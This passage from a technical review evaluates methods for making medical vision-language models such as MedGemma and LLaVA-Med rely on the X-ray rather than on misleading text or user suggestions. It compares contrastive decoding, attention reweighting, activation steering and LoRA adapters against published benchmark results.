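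MedGemma better represents what a hospital could run itself, and its results are worse. The image-first instruction did not meaningfully change its score of 0.28 with swapped text. The VIPER prompt recovered 44.2% of the answers MedGemma had lost, the highest share for any medical model. If MedGemma initially lost close to the medical-model average of 70.5% of its correct answers, it would still lose about 39% with VIPER.

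Medical training may even have made MedGemma harder to protect by prompting. All four prompts recovered fewer answers for it than for Gemma 3 4B, the general model that MedGemma's smallest version is built on (with VIPER, 44.2% against 54.3%). Xu and colleagues also applied pressure only once per question. In the prescription study, where the user could keep arguing, MedGemma-4B gave up nearly every correct answer within three messages, and VIPER hasn't been tested that way.

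## Changing attention, activations or decoding while the weights stay fixed

Someone who runs the model on local hardware can change its computation without changing its weights, whereas a prompt can only add text to its input. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a degraded input and subtracts a fraction of the resulting scores from the original ones. Attention reweighting makes the model draw more on the image tokens. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state to push it toward some behavior.

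There is little medical evidence for these methods. The MedHEval benchmark tests the first two methods, but not on text that contradicts the image. Most of the other results come from everyday photographs or from text alone.

### Seven methods on chest X-rays

In *MedHEval*, Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025) applied seven run-time methods to two versions of LLaVA-Med. The main test had 5,587 questions about 790 chest X-rays, and GPT-4 wrote the questions from radiology reports.

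| Method | What it does | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA-Med 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| VCD | Contrasts with a noisy copy of the image | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| M3ID | Contrasts with a pass that has no image | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| AVISC | Contrasts with a pass built from a few outlier image tokens | 71.2% | 66.5% |
| DAMRO | As AVISC, but picks the outliers from the image encoder's attention | 70.0% | 65.4% |
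| DoLa | Contrasts the last layer's scores with an earlier layer's | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| PAI | Raises attention to image tokens | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| OPERA | Penalizes candidate answers that lean too heavily on a few earlier tokens | 73.2% | 74.2% |

VCD, M3ID, AVISC and DAMRO all compare the real image with a worse view of it. All four lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-Med 1.5, and only AVISC clearly helped the older version. With this many questions, PAI's gains of 2.8 and 4.7 points are unlikely to be due to chance. On a second set of 3,610 questions that also covered CT and MRI scans, no method changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

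PAI's gains didn't carry over to writing reports. Chang and colleagues had the models describe 490 chest X-rays and measured the share of described findings that were missing from the radiologist's report. PAI raised this share from 20.9% to 27.3% for LLaVA-Med and from 19.7% to 24.1% for LLaVA-Med 1.5. OPERA lowered it to 16.4% for LLaVA-Med but raised it slightly for LLaVA-Med 1.5.

A third test is more closely related to text dominance, but it measures whether models use text they should rely on. Its 2,000 questions required the model to combine an X-ray with the patient's genuine history, for example to judge whether an opacity was likely related to an earlier pneumonia. All seven methods lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy, and only OPERA, PAI and DoLa improved LLaVA-Med 1.5's, by small amounts. Strengthening the image relative to the text could explain some of this drop, but not all of it,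 because DoLa targets neither the image nor the text and still hurt LLaVA-Med.

These results may understate what the methods can do, because Chang and colleagues mostly used the settings that each method's developers recommended for general images and left the search for better ones to later work. They also didn't test the methods against a user who suggests a wrong diagnosis. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, LLaVA-Med 1.5 agreed with such users almost every time.

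### The arithmetic of contrastive decoding

*MAD* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind contrastive decoding for images. If an answer depends on the image, its score should drop when the developer blurs or removes the image. If the answer comes from the text or from the model's general expectations, its score should stay about the same. Subtracting the second set of scores should therefore penalize answers that never depended on the image. For each token $w$, the new score is

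$$z_{\text{cd}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid x, q) - \alpha\,z(w \mid \tilde{x}, q)$$

where $x$ is the real image, $\tilde{x}$ the degraded one, $q$ the text and $\alpha$ the contrast weight. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding. The two passes don't have to differ in the image. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding more broadly, as using a weighted difference between any two sets of logits.

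For a yes/no question, the same formula applies to the margin:

$$m_{\text{cd}} = (1+\alpha)\,m - \alpha\,\tilde{m}$$

Suppose an old report mentions an effusion. With the current X-ray, the model's margin is +0.5, so it answers yes. Without the X-ray, the margin is +2.0. With $\alpha = 1$, contrastive decoding changes the margin to $2(0.5) - 2.0 = -1.0$ and the answer to no, which corrects a mistake if the effusion has since cleared.

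It helps to split the margin into a contribution $T$ from the text and a contribution $V$ from the image, as in Barua and colleagues' formula. The ordinary margin is $T + V$ and the margin without the image is $T$, so

$$m_{\text{cd}} = (1+\alpha)(T+V) - \alpha T = T + (1+\alpha)V$$

Contrastive decoding multiplies the image's contribution and leaves the text's unchanged. In the example, the text contributes $T = 2.0$ and the image contributes $V = -1.5$, so doubling $V$ changes their sum from 0.5 to −1.0.

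The contrast can also overturn a correct answer with the same margins. Suppose the effusion is still there but faint, and the model misreads the X-ray as mostly clear. The report and the model's original yes are both right, but the margins are again +0.5 and +2.0, so the contrast wrongly produces a no. With $\alpha = 1$, a yes that agrees with the text flips whenever adding the image cuts the text-only margin by more than half. Chest X-rays are hard for these models to read, so such cases may be common.

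Most versions include a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose original probability is below some fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's. At a tenth, the contrast can't change the answer to a yes/no question if the original margin is larger than $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. This protects confident answers whether they are right or wrong. If a report has pushed the margin to 4 in the wrong direction, the contrast can't reverse it, however clearly the model read the X-ray. The constrained method can therefore do least when text dominance is strong.

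### Does the subtraction favor the truth?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on LLaVA-1.5 with 9,000 yes/no questions about objects in everyday photographs. When the model said yes to an object that wasn't there, VCD should have shifted the margin between yes and no toward no, but in 96.5% of these cases it shifted the margin further toward yes. The average shift toward yes was 3.32 for false yes answers and 3.60 for true ones, so VCD moved nearly all of them in the same direction.

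They then replaced the second pass with a single constant, added to every margin regardless of the image. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They picked the constant using the same questions, which inflates its accuracy slightly, but one number can't overfit 9,000 questions by much. On this evidence, the gains in yes/no accuracy came from moving the threshold for saying yes. A hospital could do that with less computation by adjusting the threshold directly.

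In captioning, the gains came instead from the plausibility constraint, which made the model sample fewer unlikely words. Always choosing the top-scoring word worked better still. With LLaVA-1.5, 50.0% of captions then mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% with VCD and 57.4% with ordinary sampling. Some of the medical gains may have a similar cause, since OPERA also replaces ordinary decoding with a search over five candidate continuations.

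In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable result for some versions. They gave 2,000 photographs, each with five objects to choose from, to LLaVA-1.5 and compared the raw scores before any plausibility constraint. The model was right 71.1% of the time without contrast. In the table, ICD uses a misleading instruction for the contrast, and SID uses a pass that keeps only the least informative image tokens.

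| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AVISC | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A larger contrast weight amplifies the subtraction's effect, whether helpful or harmful. AVISC moved the scores toward the correct object on 98.3% of questions, so tripling the weight helped. VCD did so on only 41.6%, and tripling the weight hurt. SID usually moved the scores the right way, but its mistakes were large enough that a stronger contrast did net harm.

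The two studies disagree about ICD and SID, probably because they used different question formats. If a method biases the model toward yes, accuracy falls on yes/no questions, but the bias doesn't show when the model chooses among five objects because it affects all five equally. Many clinical questions ask whether one finding is present, so Bendre and colleagues' test is closer to clinical use. Results can also transfer poorly from photographs to medical images. AVISC was the best of the four methods on photographs, but it lowered LLaVA-Med 1.5's accuracy by 1.9 points in MedHEval.

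### Subtracting the user's claim

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, applied contrast to the text instead. Their method, originally called Leading Query Contrastive Decoding, has a language model rewrite the question without the user's opinion. "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't" becomes "Is there a dog in the image?" The vision-language model then scores both versions with the same image, and the method subtracts the leading version's scores from the neutral version's. The contrast weight increases with the difference between the two sets of scores.

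The tests used everyday images. On the hardest set of yes/no questions, misleading remarks lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy from 82.2% to 49.0%, and the method raised it to 85.6%. The other four models also returned to within a point of their accuracy on neutral questions. Recovery was less complete on a set of multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, where CogVLM2 fell from 63.7% to 9.2% and recovered to 47.7%.

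Most of this benefit may come from the rewriting. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the hardest yes/no set, misleading remarks left Qwen-VL with an F1 of 10.6. Rewriting alone raised it to 77.4 and the full method raised it to 84.3, so rewriting accounts for about 90% of the gain. F1 combines how many present objects the model finds with how often its yes answers are right. Another component, meant to scale the scores by how emotional the question is, has no effect as published because it multiplies every token's probability by the same number and then rescales the total to 1.

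The subtraction also has a risk that rewriting alone doesn't. If the neutral margin is $N$ and the user's claim adds $C$, then

$$m_{\text{cd}} = (1+\alpha)N - \alpha(N+C) = N - \alpha C$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the user's claim has no effect on the answer. Any larger $\alpha$ makes the claim count as evidence for the opposite answer. Suppose the correct answer is yes, the neutral margin is +1, and a correct hint adds 3. Setting $\alpha = 1$ then gives a margin of −2, so the model answers no even though the user was right. Zhao and colleagues tested correct hints and found that performance mostly held up, with some small drops. The plausibility constraint may have prevented many of these reversals.

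The method is better suited to user opinions than to clinical reports, because the findings in a report are often good evidence. Subtracting the findings of an accurate report would push the model away from the correct answer.

### Turning up attention to the image

In each layer, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. If token $j$ has a raw score $s_j$, its weight is $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Attention reweighting raises the raw scores of the image tokens before this calculation. For example, if the image tokens together get 20% of the attention, adding 0.7 to each of their scores roughly doubles their weight relative to the text, which raises their share to $0.4/(0.4+0.8)$, or 33%.

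Reweighting attention toward the image reduces attention to all of the text, including the question and instructions as well as any misleading claim. If the reweighting is strong enough, almost no attention goes to what the user asked.

Developers test a few models to choose which layers to change and how strongly, then pass on the settings that worked. For LLaVA-Med, Chang and colleagues applied PAI from layer 2 to layer 32, nearly the whole model. PAI also subtracts a small share of the scores from a pass without the image, so its results don't isolate the effect of attention. OPERA responds to attention patterns without changing them. Its default penalty was too strong for LLaVA-Med 1.5 and made it write nonsense in reports, so Chang and colleagues had to halve one of OPERA's settings.

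Attention is a plausible target, since Xu and colleagues saw it shift toward the words that apply social pressure. But Hua and colleagues found that some attention heads favor the caption and others the image, and a uniform boost across 30 layers ignores that difference. Reweighting also can't correct a misreading, which may be why PAI increased unsupported findings in reports.

### Steering the activations

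To build a steering direction, a developer gives the model the same image and question twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by an incorrect one. The developer records the activations at one layer each time and subtracts the second set from the first. Averaging over $N$ examples gives the direction

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-})$$

At run time, the software replaces each activation $a$ at that layer with $a + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. MedHEval didn't include this kind of method. The closest medical experiment is Sadanandan and Behzadan's, which held one internal feature of MedGemma-4B fixed.

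On everyday images, a single average steering direction does little. In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions about counting, depth, distance and object position. The model scored 50.9% without steering, 49.7% with an average direction and 52.3% with a random direction of the same size. They found that different kinds of questions needed directions that were nearly at right angles or even opposed, so averaging them canceled much of the signal.

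The paper's own method, MAST, groups the examples into 20 clusters and steers the model on each new question with directions from the three most similar clusters. This raised the score to 68.0% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 77.4% to 80.8% for the stronger Qwen2-VL. On depth questions, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 73.3% to 99.6%. A gain this large from adding a few vectors may partly reflect a change in how the model picks among answer options, rather than better vision.

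To choose the layer, the developer tries each one on separate validation questions and keeps the best. The best layer was 16 for LLaVA-1.5 but 4 for Qwen2-VL, so the best layer for one model is a poor guide to the best layer for another. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, steer individual attention heads instead. They use one direction for truthfulness, matched to the topic of the question, and another for visual perception. They searched 726 combinations of settings, with 11 strengths for each direction and 6 choices for the number of heads.

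On yes/no questions about everyday photographs, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.8%. The model found 86.6% of the objects present, up from 72.8%, while the share of its yes answers that were correct fell slightly, from 88.0% to 87.2%. The model mainly became more willing to say yes. That might suit a screening tool, but it wouldn't help when a false report says a finding is present.

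*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small module, 0.14% of the model's size, to adjust the model's activations. The module uses a pair of prompts describing the wanted and unwanted behavior to decide how much to adjust at each layer, so researchers don't have to choose a layer by hand. The original weights stay fixed, but the method needs training data and hardware, much as an adapter does.

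### Is steering better than a prompt?

AxBench, a text-only benchmark, tests whether a method can make a model's writing show a given concept while staying fluent and following instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat the steering methods it tested, often by a large margin. On the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, prompting scored 1.075 out of 2, while steering with a difference in average activations scored 0.322. Stronger steering made the concept more prominent but steadily damaged fluency and instruction following.

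*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, which moves the activations in several small learned steps instead of one fixed jump. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9-billion-weight version, it led by only 1.113 to 1.091, which could be chance. FLAS also isn't especially light, since it trains 97.6 million extra weights for the smaller model, about 22 times as many as Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapter for MedGemma-4B.

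It isn't clear how far the AxBench result applies to text dominance. Prompts are good at making a model write about a concept, but in the swap test, telling models to prioritize the image made almost no difference, so even a small improvement from steering would beat that prompt. A fair medical test would compare steering against a good prompt on the same conflicting reports, and would include accurate reports to check that the model still used them.

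### What it costs to run

Contrastive decoding needs a second set of scores for every token the model writes. Zhao and colleagues measured a slowdown of 19.5% to 37.1% on four models, with 2% to 3% more memory. They used four data-center graphics processors, so a clinic with one smaller card might see a larger delay. *CRoPS* (2026) extends the formula to several degraded passes, to cover different causes of error, and notes that redundant passes may add delay without any benefit. Simple steering adds almost no computation at run time, because it only adds numbers to activations the model has already computed. It does take work to prepare, since a hospital would have to collect contrasting examples and repeat the search for layer and strength whenever it changed models.

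Attention reweighting and activation steering can't be used with a sealed service. Contrastive decoding usually can't either, because most versions need the full token scores at every step. For yes/no questions, however, if the service reports scores for "Yes" and "No", a clinic can send the question once with the image and once without it, then subtract the scores itself. Zhao and colleagues' rewriting step needs no scores and works with any service that accepts text.

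## Small trained adapters and edits to the weights

Unlike the methods so far, a small adapter has to be trained on new examples, which requires access to the model's weights. Adapters have reduced flips from rewording more than any other method. Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapter for MedGemma-4B cut the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell by about two points. But in a later paper they argue that such adapters can make a model more consistent by making it rely less on the image.

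### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that turn one vector into another, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction made from two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ turns $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $n_{\text{out}}$ numbers, $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to $n_{\text{out}}$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small, and the constant $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the correction.

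At rank $r$, the correction has $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ trained weights, compared with $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$ weights in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). One matrix in each layer of MedGemma-4B turns 2,560 numbers into 10,240, so it has 26.2 million weights. Its rank-16 correction has 16 × 12,800 = 204,800 weights, or 0.8% of that number. Sadanandan and Behzadan corrected seven matrices in each of five layers, for a total of 4.38 million trained weights.

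Training fewer weights also takes less memory. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained weights but only a threefold reduction in memory, because the original weights still have to be loaded.

After training, a developer can add $BA$ to the original matrix, which keeps the model as fast as before, or store it separately so that it can be removed. Either way, every input passes through the changed layers while the adapter is on, so an adapter trained on yes/no questions about chest X-rays may also change how the model describes a CT scan.

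### A feature that changes with the wording

Before training anything, Sadanandan and Behzadan looked inside MedGemma-4B for a cause of its opposite answers to reworded questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When two wordings got opposite answers, feature 3818 at layer 17 often changed sharply. For example, its activation rose from 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?"

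To test whether the feature affected the answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan removed its change from the activations for the second wording. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which turned the "no" back into a "yes" and closed 28% of the gap. The same operation on other features closed 8% on average. In the PSF-Med tests, they repeated the removal of the original feature's change on 158 flips. This closed 45% of the gap on average but reversed only 23 of the answers, so the feature is one cause among several.

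It isn't clear what the feature represents. The adapter paper concludes that it separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, and reports an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" PSF-Med concludes that it tracks formal wording, and reports activations of 0 to 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?" Neither paper resolves the conflict.

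### Training for consistency

Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained a LoRA adapter on layers 15 to 19, around the feature, using 500 pairs of differently worded questions. Their first training loss only penalized disagreement between the two wordings. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of yes for the two wordings, counting only yes and no, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the margins. The loss they used, a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, then simplifies to

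$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-p')(m-m')$$

In the effusion example, the probabilities are 0.9998 and 0.35 and the margins differ by 9.375, so the loss is about 3.05. If the margins are equal, the loss is 0, even if both answers are wrong.

That loophole ruined the first attempt. After one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. Researchers call this mode collapse. Sadanandan and Behzadan fixed it by adding a term for accuracy, where $y$ is the correct answer:

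$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \lambda\left[-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)\right]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1. The added term means that every training question needs a verified answer.

| | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, after | PadChest, before | PadChest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Average margin difference | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

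On MIMIC-CXR, the number of flipped questions fell from 23 to 7 out of 158. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even in the worst case, where the adapter fixed all 23 flips and caused 7 new ones. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, and the sample is too small to rule out a true loss of several percentage points.

PadChest is the fairer test because the adapter was trained only on MIMIC-CXR, and the reduction there was smaller (43% against 70%). The 7.8% figure would be 19.5 of the test's 250 questions, so it must be an average or come from a different count.

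The study also has no adapter trained on the accuracy term alone for comparison. That term pushes both wordings toward the same correct answer, so it should reduce flips by itself. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much the consistency loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning.

### The wrong layers worked better

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose layers 15 to 19 because of the feature at layer 17. They then tried other layers on 355 validation questions:

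| Layers with an adapter | Average margin difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9 (chosen at random) | 0.30 |
| All 34 | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 (chosen by the analysis) | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

The random block and the block the analysis picked both have five layers, so adapter size doesn't explain the random block's better result. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early layers can stop the sensitivity to wording before it develops, which is plausible but untested. Finding the feature didn't help in choosing where to train. The adapters eliminated flips on these questions wherever they were placed, so placement changed only the margins.

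### Results on the larger benchmark

PSF-Med includes two adapted versions of MedGemma-4B, one with an adapter on layers 15 to 19 and one on all 34. It counts each rewording separately when calculating flip rates.

| Adapter | MIMIC-CXR flips | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | PadChest flips | PadChest accuracy | VinDr-CXR flips | VinDr-CXR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 88.3% | 13.1% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 57.2% |
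| Layers 15 to 19 | 4.2% | 89.9% | 7.5% | 82.1% | 8.5% | 74.7% |
| All layers | 3.3% | 84.3% | 10.3% | 40.0% | 5.8% | 53.5% |

The smaller adapter looks strong here, with fewer flips and higher accuracy in all three hospital systems. Accuracy rose by 23 points on the larger PadChest set, but by only 3 points on the balanced PadChest questions, where half the answers were yes. In another PadChest sample that Sadanandan and Behzadan used, 81% of the answers were yes. If the larger set is similar, much of the 23-point gain could come from the model answering yes more often.

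### Steady answers that don't need the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested whether adapted models stay steady by ignoring the image. They asked each question in its original form and in five rewordings, then asked the original again with the image removed. The two tests sort every question into one of four groups:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
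|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer depends on the wording | Fragile | Worst |

These are the results for MedGemma-4B on 98 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, about half with the answer yes:

| Adapter | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| Layers 15 to 19 | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
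| All layers | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |

The Dangerous share rose as the flip rate fell, with a correlation of −0.89 across ten combinations of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad flipped on only 1.5% of PadChest questions, and 98.5% of its answers were Dangerous.

Dangerous answers were also confident, with lower average entropy than Fragile ones on PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured confidence by entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is highest when yes and no are equally likely and near 0 when the model is almost certain. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor would therefore tend to let Dangerous answers through. Part of the difference is expected, because an answer with a large margin has low entropy and is also hard to flip. Comparing Dangerous answers with Ideal ones, which are equally consistent, would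 better show how the image affects confidence.

The flip rates here look much worse than in the adapter study, mainly because one disagreement among five rewordings counts as a flip, while the adapter study's formula compares a question with a single rewording. If flips were independent, a rate of 4.4% per rewording would affect $1-(1-0.044)^5$, or 20%, of questions, almost exactly the 20.4% in the table. For a rate of 14.6%, the same calculation gives 55%, somewhat above the measured 42.9%, which fits the clustering of flips seen in PSF-Med.

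The questions also differ, and the training may too. *Consistent but Dangerous* describes its adapters as trained on the consistency loss and mentions no accuracy term. In the adapter study, training on the consistency loss alone led to collapse, so partial collapse may explain some of the Dangerous answers.

### How dangerous is "Dangerous"?

A large Dangerous share doesn't by itself prove that a model ignores the image. Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but always answers "yes" when there is no image. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, the test would label 50% of its answers Dangerous, because the correct answer is "yes" half the time and those answers match the text-only baseline, even though they all came from the image.

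The correlation also follows partly from the definition of Dangerous, which requires an answer to be consistent. A model with a flip rate of 81.7% therefore can't have a Dangerous share above 18.3%, and making a model more consistent raises the share even if its use of the image stays the same. For example, the adapter on layers 15 to 19 raised the number of Dangerous answers by 32, from 25 to 57. But the number of answers that matched the text-only baseline, consistent or not, rose by only 10, from 54 to 64. The other 22 reflect a net shift out of the Worst group, whose answers match the baseline but are unstable.

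We can remove the built-in part of the correlation by comparing flip rates to total agreement with the text-only baseline (the Dangerous share plus the Worst share). The correlation across the ten combinations, calculated from the published counts, is still −0.83, but it depends heavily on two extreme PadChest results. Without them it is about −0.5, which could easily be chance with eight points. LLaVA-Rad on MIMIC-CXR is a counterexample, because its adapter lowered both the flip rate (from 30.8% to 21.8%) and the Dangerous share (from 65.4% to 56.4%).

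The adapter on all 34 layers probably did reduce MedGemma's use of the image, and the evidence for this is much stronger than for the smaller adapter. With the large adapter, removing the image changed the model's answer on only 19 of the 98 questions, so the image can't have added more than about 19 points to its accuracy. The same limit is 35 points with the smaller adapter and 45 with no adapter. For the imaginary perfect reader, the image adds 50 points.

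The labels can also mislead about accuracy. On PadChest, the original MedGemma was right on 96.2% of its Dangerous answers but only 6.2% of its Ideal ones. Ideal answers differ from the text-only baseline, so when there are only two possible answers, they must be wrong whenever the baseline is right. If the baseline usually answers yes and yes is usually correct, most Ideal answers will be wrong.

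An image-swap test checks whether the answer depends on which X-ray the model sees, while still giving the model a normal input. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each image with random others. Depending on the model, 78% to 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal ones. This supports their grouping, but a random replacement often has the same correct answer as the original, in which case the model shouldn't change its answer. Lotfinia and colleagues used a better version, which separates replacements with the opposite correct answer from those with the same one. With that separation, a model that reads every X-ray correctly would not be mistaken for one that ignores the image.

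Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each of 256 patches of a PadChest X-ray in turn and recorded how far the yes/no margin moved. For the original MedGemma, 14.8% of the effect fell inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, compared with 14.7% with the small adapter, 18.0% with the large one, and 0.5% for LLaVA-Rad. They conclude that all the MedGemma versions use the image and LLaVA-Rad barely does. These percentages don't measure the total size of the effect, so the large adapter could still have weakened it.

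They also found that MedGemma's attention maps pointed, if anything, slightly away from the patches that mattered on these images. A doctor can't use an adapted model's heatmap to check whether the model reads the X-ray.

The flip rate can be reduced without making the model rely less on the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan set feature 3818 to zero at run time, with no training, the flip rate on 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 15.6% to 10.8%. The model's agreement with its own answers to a blank image fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Rewriting every question into one standard form lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, and doing both lowered it to 9.2%. These reductions are smaller than the adapter's, but a hospital can rewrite questions without access to the model.

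### Training an adapter to depend on the image

*Consistent but Dangerous* suggests a training loss that rewards consistency only when the answer differs from the text-only baseline. But this loss would not reward the perfect reader for the half of its correct answers that match the baseline.

Rewarding a model for changing its answer when the image changes avoids that problem. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a LoRA adapter called CORAL for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They paired each training image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. They gave the model 1 point for answering correctly on the original image and another half point if its answer changed when they swapped in the similar one.

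On 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, CORAL raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.3%. The share of answers that were wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. But accuracy with a blank image rose about as much as accuracy with the real one, so the advantage of having the image stayed at around 12 or 13 points. With a scrambled image, CORAL kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the 70% figure is a bad result for their method and that the training and test benchmarks overlap.

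The choice of image pairs may be one reason. Two images count as having different answers when the answers to their own questions differ, but those questions may ask about different things. If the answer is "yes" for effusion in one image and "no" for an enlarged heart in the other, both patients may have an effusion. Some pairs have a similarity score of 1.00, so they could be the same picture used with two questions. In such cases the reward encourages the model to change a correct answer.

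Zafar and Murali (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that rewarding medical models only for correct answers during reinforcement learning improved their accuracy but weakened their dependence on the image. One model, trained only on text, did better on pathology questions with mismatched images than with the right ones.

*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) deals more directly with text dominance, because its model takes the patient's previous report as input when writing a new one. Training sometimes hid the previous report and also penalized the model when another patient's scans worked just as well. Reliance on the image, measured by swapping scans, rose by 47%, while report quality fell by 1.5%. That reliance was very low to begin with, so the scans still had only a small effect on the score. Hiding the previous report during training is simple, though, and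 should also work with chest X-rays.

### Learning from a better image model

If a model follows the text because it interprets images poorly, training could target its image interpretation. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) does this with a method called MedAlign. The teacher is UniMed-CLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their descriptions. The student is LLaVA-Med 1.5 or HuatuoGPT-Vision, both medical vision-language models.

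MedAlign adds two terms to ordinary LoRA training, both applied at layer 20. For the first, it calculates how similar every pair of image patches looks to the teacher, $S^e_{ij}$, and to the student, $S^x_{ij}$, and penalizes the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(S^e_{ij}-S^x_{ij}\right)^2$$

The student should then represent two patches of liver similarly if the teacher does. The second term pushes the student's attention toward the parts of the image that the teacher attends to. Here the middle layers worked best and the early ones made results worse, the opposite of the result for rewording. That would make sense if models process wording and image content at different depths, but nobody has compared the two on one model.

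The gains over ordinary LoRA training were consistent but small. For LLaVA-Med 1.5, the score on open-ended VQA-RAD questions rose from 37.0 to 39.6. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it rose from 74.4% to 74.8%, apparently one more correct answer. On MIMIC-CXR reports, a score for clinical findings rose from 25.0 to 25.7 for LLaVA-Med and from 27.6 to 29.5 for HuatuoGPT-Vision.

Chang and colleagues didn't test MedAlign on images with contradictory text. Reading the images better should help in such cases because it strengthens the visual evidence, but gains of this size are unlikely to outweigh a report that states the wrong finding. The attention term also relies on attention showing what a model uses, and the patch-covering experiment on MedGemma gives reason to doubt that it does.

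### Adapters that leave other inputs alone

A hospital that has validated a model for chest X-rays may want to add something new without disturbing that work. LoRA can't guarantee this while it is switched on, because it changes the calculation for every input. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, put a gate in front of the adapter. If $h$ is the output of a layer and $A(h)$ is the adapter's correction, then

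$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + A(h) & \text{if the input is of the new type} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the gate is closed, the software skips the adapter entirely, so the model performs the same operations as before and gives exactly the same output, however long the adapter has trained. Tonmoy and colleagues confirmed this by comparing outputs for text, images and video, and found no difference. The adapter also improved searches with thermal images, raising the share that found the right description among the top ten results from 22% to about 78%.

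The model was a general search model that turns inputs into vectors, so its performance on medical questions is unknown. The guarantee also depends on the gate routing each input correctly. A thermal image has the same format as an ordinary photograph, so the surrounding software has to specify which one it is sending, and a routing mistake would result in the wrong calculation.

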